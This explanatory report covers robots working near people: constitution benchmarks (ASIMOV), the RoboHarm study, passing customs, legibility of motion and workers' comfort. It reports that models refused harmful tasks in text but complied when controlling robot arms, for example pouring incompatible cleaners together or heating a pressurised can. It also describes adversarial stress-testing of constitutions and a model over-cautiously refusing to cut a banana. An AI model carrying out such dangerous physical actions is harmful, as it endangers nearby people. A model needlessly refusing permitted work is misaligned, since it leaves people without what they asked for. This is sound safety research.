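Sermanet and colleagues also used injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. A language model turned the reports into situations with instructions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put out "wet floor" signs or leave without doing so. The reports supplied test questions and could supply rules too, but the rules in the robot constitutions they tested came from the images.

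To turn thousands of rules into a constitution, software added a rule only if the existing ones didn't cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. A language model then looked for cases where a rule would give the wrong result and amended that rule. For instance, Asimov's first law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

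### What the first ASIMOV benchmark found

The resulting test questions make up the ASIMOV benchmark. Each describes or shows a situation and gives an instruction. People vote on whether the instruction is undesirable, and the model's score is the percentage of its answers that match theirs. A model that guesses would score about 50%.

Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in two ways. In normal mode, the model used its ordinary judgement. In adversary mode, they reversed its sense of good and bad but still told it to follow the constitution. This tested how much protection the text gives if the model goes wrong. The table shows some of their results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model.

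| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The average rises by almost 26 points from the first row to the last, but most of the gain comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the longest constitution adds only about four points. The comparison also favours constitutions, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because without one the model has to answer whether an instruction is desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule.

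A 929-character constitution based on the idea of a good person scored 88.8% in normal mode, slightly more than the longest one, but only 61.3% in adversary mode. A short constitution may therefore be enough if the model's judgement is sound, and the main reason to use a long one is to guard against poor judgement. The longest is about the length of a short novel, so few site managers would read it, and including it in every prompt would slow the robot down.

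Constitutions can also make a model too cautious. In a live demonstration, a model correctly objected to using a knife on someone's hand, but another time it objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. A warehouse robot with a similar rule might refuse to open a cardboard box.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest that different sites may need different constitutions. For example, a factory might want robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to keep working. They want people to review and edit the generated rules, and they say the constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

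### Harder tests and newer models

In the second edition, ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues asked models to judge the effects of actions, follow rules about a robot's body, and decide when to step in, as well as to recognise danger. They tested models that were current in September 2025.

On average, the three best models correctly named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time. The top score for judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk was 74%. The models also did worse on videos than on text. In the video test, they had to find the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by an average of 0.75 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres.

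The results were worst for rules about the robot's own limits, including the weight rule in the example above. Each model saw an image and had to point to the objects that a robot could handle without breaking a given rule. The best model pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%. This suggests that mistakes like the one with the bolts are common.

After Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model on 200 pairs of images and rules, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models they had tested. But they made the training examples the same way as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real cameras and boxes.

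Google's 2026 edition, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how the reasoning model controls the action model, including whether it refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises that a task is impossible, and asks a person when it is unsure. These abilities closely match the conditions for refusal in the previous section. Parada says Gemini Robotics ER 2 is Google's safest robotics model so far at following safety rules and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only when the area was clear.

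Other results for the same model are less reassuring. Hansen and Xu tested it on videos of tasks, asking it to estimate how far along each task was, to the nearest fifth. It was right 57.4% of the time. A robot needs this kind of judgement to follow a rule against letting go of a box before it rests on the trolley. When the model had to find the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

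Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's uses and limits, also forbids customers from using the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and anywhere else that a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A humanoid carrying boxes among staff could easily fall under that ban. Parada describes stopping for people as a key requirement in safety standards, but under these terms customers cannot rely on the model to meet that requirement and need a separate safety controller.

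### Refusing in text, complying with arms

In 2024, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues warned in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that language models could direct robots to do harm. In October 2026, Sun, Leet and colleagues published *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, which introduced RoboHarm, a test of physical harm, and applied it to much newer models. RoboHarm doesn't cover discrimination, such as a delivery robot treating patients differently because of their ethnicity, so its results can't show whether newer models discriminate less.

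RoboHarm has five tasks for a two-armed robot at a table. In the one openly violent task, the robot has to stab "the thing that's not the bread", a baby doll. The other four sound ordinary but are dangerous. They involve a can of compressed air and a burner, a screwdriver and a toaster, a lithium power bank and a pot of water, and two cleaning products that should never be mixed.

Sun and colleagues gave the tasks to seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They changed only how each model responded, from answering in text to controlling the robot, first in simulation.

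| What the model did | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Gave a user written instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan after being told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote a program for the robot, without images | 25% |
| Chose gripper positions from camera images | 19% |
| Did the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Chose joint angles from camera images | 19% |

On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they chose gripper positions. Three of them also chose joint angles and refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

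Sun and colleagues read the records of the real trials to find out why. Sometimes a model misidentified the object, as when GPT-6 Sol mistook the doll for a bag. In other trials, the model identified the object but didn't work out what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 still tried to pour the two cleaning products together in 18 of the 21 trials in which it read both labels. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in any of the 174 trials where it agreed to put the can on the burner, although the same models mention these dangers in text.

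In a few trials, a model recognised the doll and stabbed it anyway. Sun and colleagues argue that the safety training these models received in text did not carry over to physical action. The doll test is weak evidence on its own, because stabbing a doll harms nobody and both Claude models had been willing to explain it in text. The can test is better evidence. Models that were told what the objects were refused to plan that task in 51 of 70 text samples, but they never refused it when they controlled the simulated gripper and were given the same list of objects.

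Of 214 refusals on safety grounds, only 12 came after the robot had started the task. In 11 of those 12, the model could have noticed the danger in its first image. The models seem to check for harm at the start and rarely again. This is a particular concern for robots that work near people because, for example, a warehouse technician may kneel behind a pallet after the robot has agreed to push it.

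Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task, and an AI model judged the simulated trials. They also note that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, which would make refusals even rarer in ordinary use. RoboHarm mostly measures the caution that models learned in training, so it doesn't show whether a written rule against heating pressurised cans would have helped.

### Why a high score is not a guarantee

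In ASIMOV's written questions, someone has already picked out the relevant facts, such as the wet floor and the students about to arrive. A robot has to notice those facts for itself while it is moving, perhaps with a box blocking its camera. RoboHarm suggests that noticing is not the only difficulty, because telling the models what was on the table did not make them refuse more often.

Even a perfect score on the first ASIMOV benchmark would prove little about rare failures. If a model matched people's answers to all 1,140 questions that people had answered, its error rate could still be as high as 0.26%, by the statistical rule used earlier for Agility's accident record. At that rate, a robot that faced ten such decisions an hour could make a mistake about every 38 hours, whereas Digit's safety controller is allowed less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

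That calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the questions resemble the robot's work and that errors happen at random. But a robot whose model mistakes one object for another may do so every time it sees that object, and so will every other robot running the same model. People can also persuade models to break their rules.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a safety controller's guarantees are conditional too, because they depend on what the sensors can detect, how accurate the engineers' assumptions are, and whether the computer is fast enough. But engineers can test these conditions one by one, which they can't yet do for a model's obedience to a written rule.

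Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The company's models are designed to stop when people enter their working area, but it cautions that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Hazards that only a model can recognise

The best argument for written rules is that some dangers never trigger a safety controller. Suppose a robot in a hospital kitchen passes a hot pan to a child. It moves slowly, stays within every force limit and never touches the child, so the controller doesn't stop it. Jindal and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot hands a child hot coffee. Sermanet and colleagues add serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and putting a soft toy on a stove. Engineers could write a sensor rule for any one of these dangers, but not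 for dangers nobody has thought of.

This is a good reason to use a model in addition to the controller, but RoboHarm's hazards are of this kind and the models usually missed them. The same models recognise many of the dangers in text, so it may help to have a second model read a written description of each proposed step before the robot moves. "Put the compressed-air can on the burner" is easier to reject than a list of gripper positions. The description would have to name the object correctly, and the check would have to run again whenever the scene changed. Sermanet and colleagues tried a similar check on seven dangerous driving commands. Their best versions caught all seven, while several others caught only five. Seven commands are far too few to predict how well such a check would work in a warehouse.

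Operators can deal with known hazards now, without waiting for better models. A site manager worried about hot pans can keep the robot out of the kitchen. If it has to work there, the manager can have it set every pan on a counter for staff to pick up, so that it never has to judge whether someone is a child.

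## Human-like manners: passing, yielding and signalling

A robot that never touches anyone can still get in people's way. If a hospital delivery robot steers to the same side as a nurse coming towards it, both have to stop, and if it waits in the middle of a doorway, nobody can get through. People mostly avoid these problems with each other because each has a fair idea of what the other will do. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, point out that many of the norms people follow when moving around each other are pure convention. Passing on the left is no better than passing on the right until most people choose one, but after that, following the custom prevents conflicts.

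If two people meet head-on and each picks a side at random, they block each other half the time. If each keeps right nine times out of ten, they block each other in only 18% of meetings (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A robot that picks its side at random and a person will block each other in 50% of meetings, however consistently the person keeps right, and the person will usually be the one who has to give way.

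### Hanson's case for a common protocol

The economist Robin Hanson argues for a shared minimum of robot manners in *The Robot Protocol*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He writes that robots in public may differ enormously in body and intelligence, but that if they are to mix smoothly with people, we will probably expect them all to share a few social abilities, such as responding sensibly to "Who are you?" and "Get out of my way". People would adopt matching norms for dealing with robots. Hanson calls these abilities and norms together a robot protocol.

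He expects the protocol to hold across many places and to be hard to change once makers and the public have adapted to it. It therefore can't be tailored to what one kind of robot does cheaply in one setting. It should include only abilities that people especially value and that cost little almost everywhere. Robots would probably also have to find and obey posted rules. A person on call could answer whatever a robot can't.

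Hospitals clearly need a common minimum standard, because visitors can't be expected to study each make of robot in the corridor. Warehouses need one less, because the employer can train permanent staff on one fleet, though an agency worker on a first shift is in much the same position as a hospital visitor.

One detailed standard probably would not suit every country. *ACME* (2026), a dataset on how people and robots move around each other in several cultures, treats how close is too close, which side of a corridor to keep to and how to yield in a tight space as cultural and societal conventions. A protocol could require robots to pass on the local side and leave the side as a setting.

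Hanson may be right about persistence for only the human half of the protocol. A maker can change a thousand robots with an overnight update, but visitors will go on expecting what they have seen before. Bad early choices would therefore be hard to undo, so it makes sense to borrow manners that people already have.

Some abilities on his list are also much harder to provide than others. A printed name and telephone number are enough to answer "Who are you?". Moving aside on request takes speech recognition and some free floor. Responding to "You are hurting me" is harder, because the robot has to choose between stopping, backing away and lifting something, and the wrong choice could make the injury worse. Keeping a person on call also adds staffing costs. If each of 20 robots needs a minute of help every ten minutes, the site needs two people helping robots full-time, and neither could respond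 fast enough for someone with a trapped foot.

Almost all of Hanson's examples are things people say to each other. Two people in a corridor usually settle who goes where without speaking, so a protocol for robots also needs rules about movement.

### Personal space

The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones and called the subject proxemics. Roboticists have adopted both the zones and the term. Francis and colleagues extend the intimate zone to 0.45 metres and the personal zone to 1.2 metres, with social space beyond. These distances are meant to keep people comfortable, and a robot has to respect them as well as the separation distance.

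Some planners draw a circle around each person and forbid the robot to cross it, according to *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023). This works in a lobby but can fail in a corridor. Suppose the corridor is 2.4 metres wide, the robot 0.6 and the person 0.5, and each keeps 10 centimetres from the wall. The gap between them is 1.1 metres, just inside the personal zone, so a robot forbidden to come within 1.2 metres could not pass. People accept less distance in corridors. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) treats 0.8 metres between the centres of person and robot as a comfortable passing distance.

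Hall studied the distances people keep from each other, but *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) notes that the right distance from a machine depends on its size and speed. It also depends on the machine's job. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should arguably stay further away from people than one that guides them.

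### How a planner follows a custom

An engineer can build a custom into a robot's route planner as a constraint, which rules some routes out, or as a penalty, which makes the planner less likely to choose them. Suppose two colleagues are talking in the middle of a hall. The straight route between them is 10 metres and the route around them is 12. If the penalty for cutting through a conversation is 5 metres, the straight route counts as 15 metres and the robot goes around. If a parked bed blocks the way around and the next shortest route is 20 metres, the robot goes between the colleagues. Under a constraint, it would take the 20-metre route.

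A robot delivering linen should probably take a longer route to stay out of people's way. Francis and colleagues give the opposite case of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than politeness. They treat context as changing the weights on the other goals, such as politeness. Engineers can set these weights by hand or infer them from how people behave, according to *SoGuDiff* (2026), which presents a way to adjust a robot's navigation style. More recently, researchers have had a vision-language model score each possible action against a written prompt, which anyone can reword to suit a different custom.

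**Passing side.** Engineers have coded "keep right" as a constraint, and one robot wheelchair learned the custom by observing pedestrians, as *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* reports. It is usually better to penalise leaving the right-hand side than to forbid it, so that when someone with a trolley approaches on the wrong side, the robot can cross over instead of staying in their way.

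**Doors.** The usual custom is to wait outside, off to one side, until the other person is through. A planner can treat the doorway as a space for one and add a penalty for entering while someone is approaching. But a robot that always yields may never get through a busy door, and two such robots would wait for each other forever. One remedy is to reduce the penalty as the robot waits. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) tests robots at a narrow doorway and at a crossing where the person stops and waves the robot on, so the robot has to know when to stop yielding. A reader's comment under Hanson's post relays the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people get angry at "rude" self-driving cars and take advantage of "polite" ones. Similarly, staff who learn that a robot always waits will stop giving it a turn.

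A robot with an ordinary planner treats the people in a queue as obstacles and takes the shortest path past them to the counter. Programmers can make it wait its turn by setting its destination to the space behind the last person and letting it move forward as the queue does. Recognising a queue is harder than coding this behaviour, because three people standing near a hatch may only be chatting.

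**Conversations.** *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) observes that a penalty for entering personal space already protects most groups, because people who are talking stand close together. If two people stand 1.5 metres apart, personal-space circles with a 1.2-metre radius overlap and leave no free path. Circles with a 0.45-metre radius leave a 0.6-metre gap, which a narrow robot would go through. A planner with small circles therefore needs a separate penalty for splitting a group. *SoGuDiff* reports that keeping groups intact reduces discomfort with little loss of efficiency.

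People expect those inside a lift to come out before anyone enters. A penalty on positions can't express this custom because it concerns the order of actions. The robot has to wait beside the doors, check that nobody else is coming out, check that there is room, and then enter. If a person is also waiting, both may hesitate. Francis and colleagues suggest that the robot should take the initiative and propose that the person go first.

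### Legibility and predictability

All of these customs work better if people can tell early what the robot is about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two qualities that can conflict, though earlier work had tended to treat them as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement quickly and confidently.

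Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer's guess with this formula:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

- G is a possible goal, S is where the robot started and Q is where it is now.
- C is the cost of the path so far, such as its length.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the same from the start.
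- P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand.
- Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

A goal counts as likely if the robot's path so far has been an efficient way to get there. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the guess depends on how much closer the robot has moved to each one.

Suppose a robot starts six metres from a wall with two doors, one a metre to the left of its centre line and the other a metre to the right. It is going to the right-hand door. It can drive there in a straight line, or first head for a point 2 metres ahead and 1.2 metres to the right, then turn towards the door. The bent path is 25 centimetres longer. The table gives the probability that an observer assigns to the right-hand door, if the observer initially considers both doors equally likely and path length is measured in units of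 25 centimetres.

| Progress towards the wall | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 56% | 72% |
| 2 metres | 66% | 90% |
| 3 metres | 78% | 94% |
| 4 metres | 91% | 97% |

The straight path is more predictable, and the bent one is more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility as the average probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole journey, with more weight on the early part:

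Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) can be the time remaining. If the robot approaches the wall at a steady pace, the straight path scores about 0.67 and the bent path about 0.80.

Goyal and colleagues use a larger unit of cost to model an observer who is watching less closely. With a unit of one metre, the figures after two metres drop to 54% for the straight path and 64% for the bent one, so a distracted person learns less from either path.

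The formula also scores a path higher the more it bends, but extra bending helps real observers only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa showed people online a video of a dot heading for one of two goals and asked them to stop it once they knew which. With 297 usable answers, legibility rose as the permitted bend grew, but only up to a middle setting. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path. They were more confident about the moderately bent path than about the straight or the most exaggerated one, and more of them suspected that the dot was going to neither goal when they saw the most exaggerated path.

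### What happens when a robot breaks the convention

In a corridor, the formula can be correct but unhelpful. Driving straight to the far end is both predictable and legible, but a picker coming the other way wants to know which side the robot will pass her on, not where it is going. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 45 people in a mock corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Each participant walked the length of the corridor putting up stickers while a wheeled robot came the other way. They did this six times for each of five methods of choosing the robot's path.

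The researchers counted a pass as settled once the predicted gap was above 0.8 metres and stayed there. They measured how long before the closest point this happened. Participants rated the robot on nine-point scales.

| How the robot chose its path | Settled before closest point | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided collisions only | 0.28 s | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Signalled its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 | 3.09 |
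| Signalled a side picked at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Signalled the side the person seemed to be leaving free | 1.16 s | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Reinforced whichever side was emerging | 1.63 s | 5.75 | 2.52 |

People had a convention about which side to pass on, and 69% of all encounters followed it. When the robot only avoided collisions, the person in effect chose the side, and 76% of passes followed the convention. The robot that chose its side at random followed the convention only about half the time, but people settled on a side nearly a second earlier with it, presumably because it made its choice obvious.

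A robot therefore got past people better by breaking the custom clearly than by following it vaguely. But people rated the random-side robot no more competent than the one that only avoided collisions, and less comfortable than the one that adapted to them. One participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". These results are the closest available to a test of rudeness, but Goyal and colleagues did not vary convention and clarity separately, so it is unclear how much people disliked the robot for passing on the wrong side and how much for keeping to the side it had chosen.

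The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres a second, which gave people plenty of time. The participants came from a university and had an average age of 22. By the researchers' measure, even the robot that settled passes earliest did only 23% of the work of avoiding a collision, and the people did the rest.

In a second study, 45 other people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They rated all the robots about the same, but they settled on a side 2.35 seconds before passing the robot that reinforced the emerging side, compared with 0.81 seconds for the one that only avoided collisions. A staff survey would have missed this difference. In corridors, it seems best for the robot to pick the conventional side early, steer visibly towards it, and switch if the person has already chosen the other side.

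### Lights, sounds, speech and gaze

A robot can't signal by steering when it is standing still or hidden by a wall, so makers add other signals. In 2023 the German machinery makers' association VDMA published a recommendation on designing visible and audible signals for driverless industrial trucks. It is voluntary and covers one family of machines, but it is a step towards a protocol like Hanson's. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) used a test truck whose four coloured LED strips and loudspeaker followed the recommendation. The truck slowed down and flashed amber before swerving round a person.

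In *Interactions Between Workers and Automated Guided Vehicles* (Han, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), participants worked among automated guided vehicles (AGVs) in virtual reality. One AGV was a plain control, another predicted people's movements, and a third predicted them and also showed its intentions with light strips, whose patterns an online survey had helped to choose. People felt significantly safer around the third than around the control, but those two differ in both prediction and lights, so the comparison can't show how much the lights contributed.

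In an earlier study, Howey and van der Anker (2023) report that signals and driving behaviour can both make an AGV's movement easier to predict. But there are indications that people rely mainly on how the vehicle is moving and don't consider lights or sounds at all, so the lights may help less than makers hope.

The two findings are compatible because Han and colleagues asked people how safe they felt, whereas the earlier study concerned what people use to guess where a vehicle will go. A light may reassure someone without helping them choose which side to pass on. People must also learn what the light means, since flashing amber could mean "turning", "reversing" or "fault".

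Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but people who work among 20 beeping robots will soon learn to ignore the beeps. Speech can be more exact. Francis and colleagues suggest phrases such as "on your left", and compare them to restaurant staff calling out "corner" before a blind bend. A spoken warning would help the picker at her blind corner, where she can't see the robot's steering, however legible it is. Speech works less well on a ward at night, or for someone who doesn't know the language.

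A robot can use its gaze to signal silently to one person in a group. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* that people interpret a humanoid's gaze, posture and motion as signs of intent. But the robot's cameras may be in its chest or point in several directions at once, so the direction of its head doesn't necessarily show what it has detected.

On this evidence, a robot should move in a way that shows which side it will pass on, and use sound to warn people at blind corners. Lights are most useful for showing what movement can't, especially that a stationary robot is about to move. The signals must also match the robot's movement, because a robot that indicates left and drives right is worse than one with no lights.

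### Whether human likeness misleads

Agility's Digit 5 can sit down when someone comes close. In the Futurism article *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the robot "cowers in apparent fear and drops to its knees". Agility called this "assuming a seated position", and its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the robot's "mitigations" depend on what sort of human presence it detects. The article is partly a joke, but the movement is easy to read as fear because a person who dropped like that would be frightened.

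Critics of human likeness object that it suggests abilities or feelings a robot doesn't have, and one of the British Principles of Robotics is that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. In a warehouse, a worker who thinks the robot is afraid of her may assume that it always notices her, and stop watching it. Another may think a kneeling robot has shut down and reach across it for a tote, though its motors may still be on. A third may step out from behind a rack to make the robot kneel again.

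A designer could also mislead people on purpose. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one hides it.

Defenders of familiar cues reply that people understand them without training. A patient's relative who has never read the manual still knows what it means when someone stops at a door and stands aside. In a hospital, this is a serious advantage over a code of coloured lights.

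The reply supports human-like manners better than it supports a human-like appearance. The robot in Goyal and colleagues' corridor was a wheeled machine, and people still settled earlier on how to pass it when it steered clearly to one side. Giving a robot arms also does not guarantee that people will expect it to move as a human would. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to draw the path they expected a hand or a dot to take to an object. Participants mostly drew a straight line for a human and for the dot, but for HERB, a robot with two arms, their drawings split between straight and curved paths.

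The researchers then asked five more people about HERB, and each imagined a different movement, so knowing how people reach was not enough to predict how this robot would. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the object next to the target, another thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp from above.

A humanoid's cues are also familiar only if the robots around it use the same ones, and Nguyen and colleagues list consistent social behaviour across a fleet as an open problem. If one robot turns its head towards people it has detected and another turns its head at random, a visitor used to the first will misread the second's head turns as a sign that it has detected someone.

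Human-like cues are easiest to defend when the obvious interpretation leads people to do the right thing. Standing aside at a door passes this test, and so does a head that turns towards someone only when the sensors have detected them. Digit's sitting passes in part, because people who see it sit are right to think it has noticed them but may be wrong to think it has switched off. Agility could address that mistake by keeping a light on while the motors have power, though the operator would have to tell staff what the light means.

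## Comfort: whether staff feel safe and at ease

Staff may dislike working near a robot even if it passes on the expected side, signals clearly and never touches anyone. Their comfort has three parts: feeling physically safe, feeling in control, and not feeling that the robot threatens their jobs. They feel in control when they can influence what the robot does, or at least plan their own work around it.

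A worker can feel physically safe, in control or secure in their job without feeling the other two. A picker whose robots always pass slowly and at a distance may feel physically safe, even though the robots set her pace and her manager has said they will replace half the shift. A technician who can stop, restart and reroute every robot on the site feels in control, but he dreads reaching into one and expects the next model to diagnose its own faults. A nurse in a hospital that can't fill its vacancies doesn't fear for her job, but she flinches when a heavy robot cart swings past and can't stop it interrupting her drug round. A rule about passing distance would help with the nurse's flinching, but it wouldn't help the picker, whose robots already keep their distance.

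Most research concerns physical safety, but a person's perceived safety, or how safe they feel near a robot, can differ from how safe they are. Researchers also study perceived safety under names such as comfort, stress, fear and anxiety, according to a survey by Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021). They measure it with questionnaires, bodily signs such as heart rate, observations of behaviour, or a device that people use during the encounter to report how they feel.

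### Ten workers and a driverless truck

Howey and colleagues used a device of the last kind to study the truck with amber warning lights described earlier. They recruited ten employees at the Hamburg site of Still, a forklift maker. All ten worked in truck assembly or internal logistics, and four had considerable experience with AGVs. Half were 50 or older, and nine were men. The study is unusual in using workers, since most experiments on robots and comfort use students.

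Each worker stood still while the truck drove towards them at up to 1.6 metres a second, slowed to 0.8 and swerved round them. The researchers programmed three manoeuvres, one that kept only the minimum safety distances allowed, one that left generous room and one in between. The workers held a controller with a pressure-sensitive trigger and squeezed it harder the more threatened they felt. They faced the truck both in reality and in a virtual copy of the scene.

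| Manoeuvre | Trials with any trigger use, real | Same, virtual | Average time trigger held, real | Same, virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 75% | 90% | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |
| Widest | 20% | 30% | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |

The researchers also combined pressure and distance into one score, ∫ T(s) ds, where T is the trigger pressure, from 0 to 1, and s is the distance the truck has travelled. Squeezing the trigger fully while the truck covers two metres gives a score of 2. In the real encounters, the closest manoeuvre averaged 2.0 and the other two averaged 0.7 each. By this measure, nearly all the benefit came from widening the pass from the closest distance to the middle one.

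After each run, the workers rated the manoeuvre on a five-point scale from "much too unsafe" to "much safer than necessary". Most gave the closest real pass a 2. The widest real pass had a median of 4, on the "safer than necessary" side. Leaving too much room can therefore seem wasteful to workers, and it slows the truck down.

Finally, the workers designed their own manoeuvre in virtual reality, testing and adjusting it as often as they liked. They tended to combine the sideways distance of the middle manoeuvre with the early swerve of the widest one. Howey and colleagues put the preferred passing distance at 1.5 to 2 metres.

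The paper gives the distances of its three manoeuvres from the person to the centre of the truck. If the preferred range is measured the same way, the clear gap beside a truck one metre wide is about half a metre smaller than the stated distance. A person and a truck that each keep 10 centimetres from the wall would then need an aisle about 2.5 to 3 metres wide.

The study's most useful finding is that robots passing workers at the minimum permitted distance made them uneasy in three out of four trials. Meeting the safety limits therefore doesn't guarantee that staff feel comfortable. European law requires robot makers to reduce psychological stress but doesn't specify an acceptable level, and this study at least gives them a distance to start from.

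But ten people are too few to set an exact figure. One worker who reacted differently could shift each percentage by about ten points, and scores for the closest pass varied so much that their standard deviation was as large as their average. Howey works for the same group as the company that makes the truck, and the workers were employees of that company, so they may have been more at ease with the truck than strangers would be. Everyone stood still, and the researchers did not test different speeds. A picker walking towards the truck with her arms full might want more room, or might mind less because she can step aside.

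The wider manoeuvres also began earlier. The workers named both distance and timing as sources of discomfort, but the study can't show how much each contributed. They designed their own manoeuvres only in virtual reality, where on average they judged the truck to be closer and faster than in real life, so they may have asked for more space than they would want on a real floor.

### Speed and a robot that comes round a bend

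Virtual reality seems to have had the opposite effect in a larger experiment, where hardly anyone was afraid. Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (2026), had 56 adults in West Virginia load boxes onto a simulated AMR. Images projected on three walls and the floor showed a warehouse. The participants, whose average age was 25, had all worked in a place such as a factory, warehouse or stockroom, but only nine had worked with robots.

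In each trial, the participant walked to a shelf, picked up a virtual box, put it on the robot when it arrived and walked back. The robot travelled at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres a second and carried shelves 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres high. The route to the box was either straight or curved round the end of a shelf. Every participant did all 18 combinations in random order and, after each one, rated their surprise and fear from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

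| Robot speed | Surprise, straight route | Surprise, curved route | Fear, straight route | Fear, curved route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.05 | 1.29 |

Speed made a difference only on the curved route. Haney and colleagues think this is because people could see the robot better on the straight one. If they are right, a fast robot disturbs people mainly when it appears suddenly, and opening up a blind corner could improve comfort as much as slowing the robot everywhere. The robot's height had no effect on surprise or fear, though people found the tallest one more tiring to load.

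Slowing the robot below 1.0 metre a second did not measurably reduce fear or surprise, and it made the work slower. On the curved route, people took 5.3 seconds to load a box at the slowest speed and 3.0 seconds at the middle one, presumably because they had to hold the box until the robot came. Over 200 boxes, the difference adds up to about seven and a half minutes. Haney and colleagues suggest that about 1.0 metre a second may suit this kind of task best.

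Even the highest fear rating, 1.29, is close to "never". The researchers acknowledge that people knew a virtual robot could not hurt them, which left the ratings little room to vary. The experiment gives better evidence for the effect of the bend than for the comfort of any particular speed. Haney and colleagues review earlier experiments with real robots, which had mixed results on speed. In some, people accepted a slower robot closer to them or trusted it more, while in others speed made no difference to how safe they felt. Sudden changes of speed may matter more than speed itself.

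*Look Further* (2026) tested three ways for a delivery robot to meet a person in a straight corridor of an apartment building, with a hidden human controlling the robot. The robot stopped at a set distance, kept to one side the whole way, or started in the middle and moved aside. People preferred to see it move aside. But when it swerved only two or four metres away, the abrupt movement made people feel less safe here too. At six metres they still found it uncomfortably close, and at ten some were confused about what it was doing, so the researchers settled on eight metres. If the robot and the person close the gap at a combined two metres a second, the person has four seconds to see which way the robot is going.

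The workers in Hamburg also wanted the robot to swerve early. In narrow corridors, operators can meet this preference more easily than the preferred gap of 1.5 to 2 metres, because moving aside early takes no extra width. In a busy corridor, though, the robot may rarely have eight clear metres ahead of it.

### What most experiments leave out

For *A Literature Review on Safety Perception and Trust during Human–Robot Interaction*, Haney and Liang (2024) looked for every experiment on the safety of mobile robots or trust in them that could apply to industry. They started with 937 articles published before August 2022 and read 138 in full. Fifty met their criteria, which required, among other things, that people had interacted with a robot and that the task resembled industrial work.

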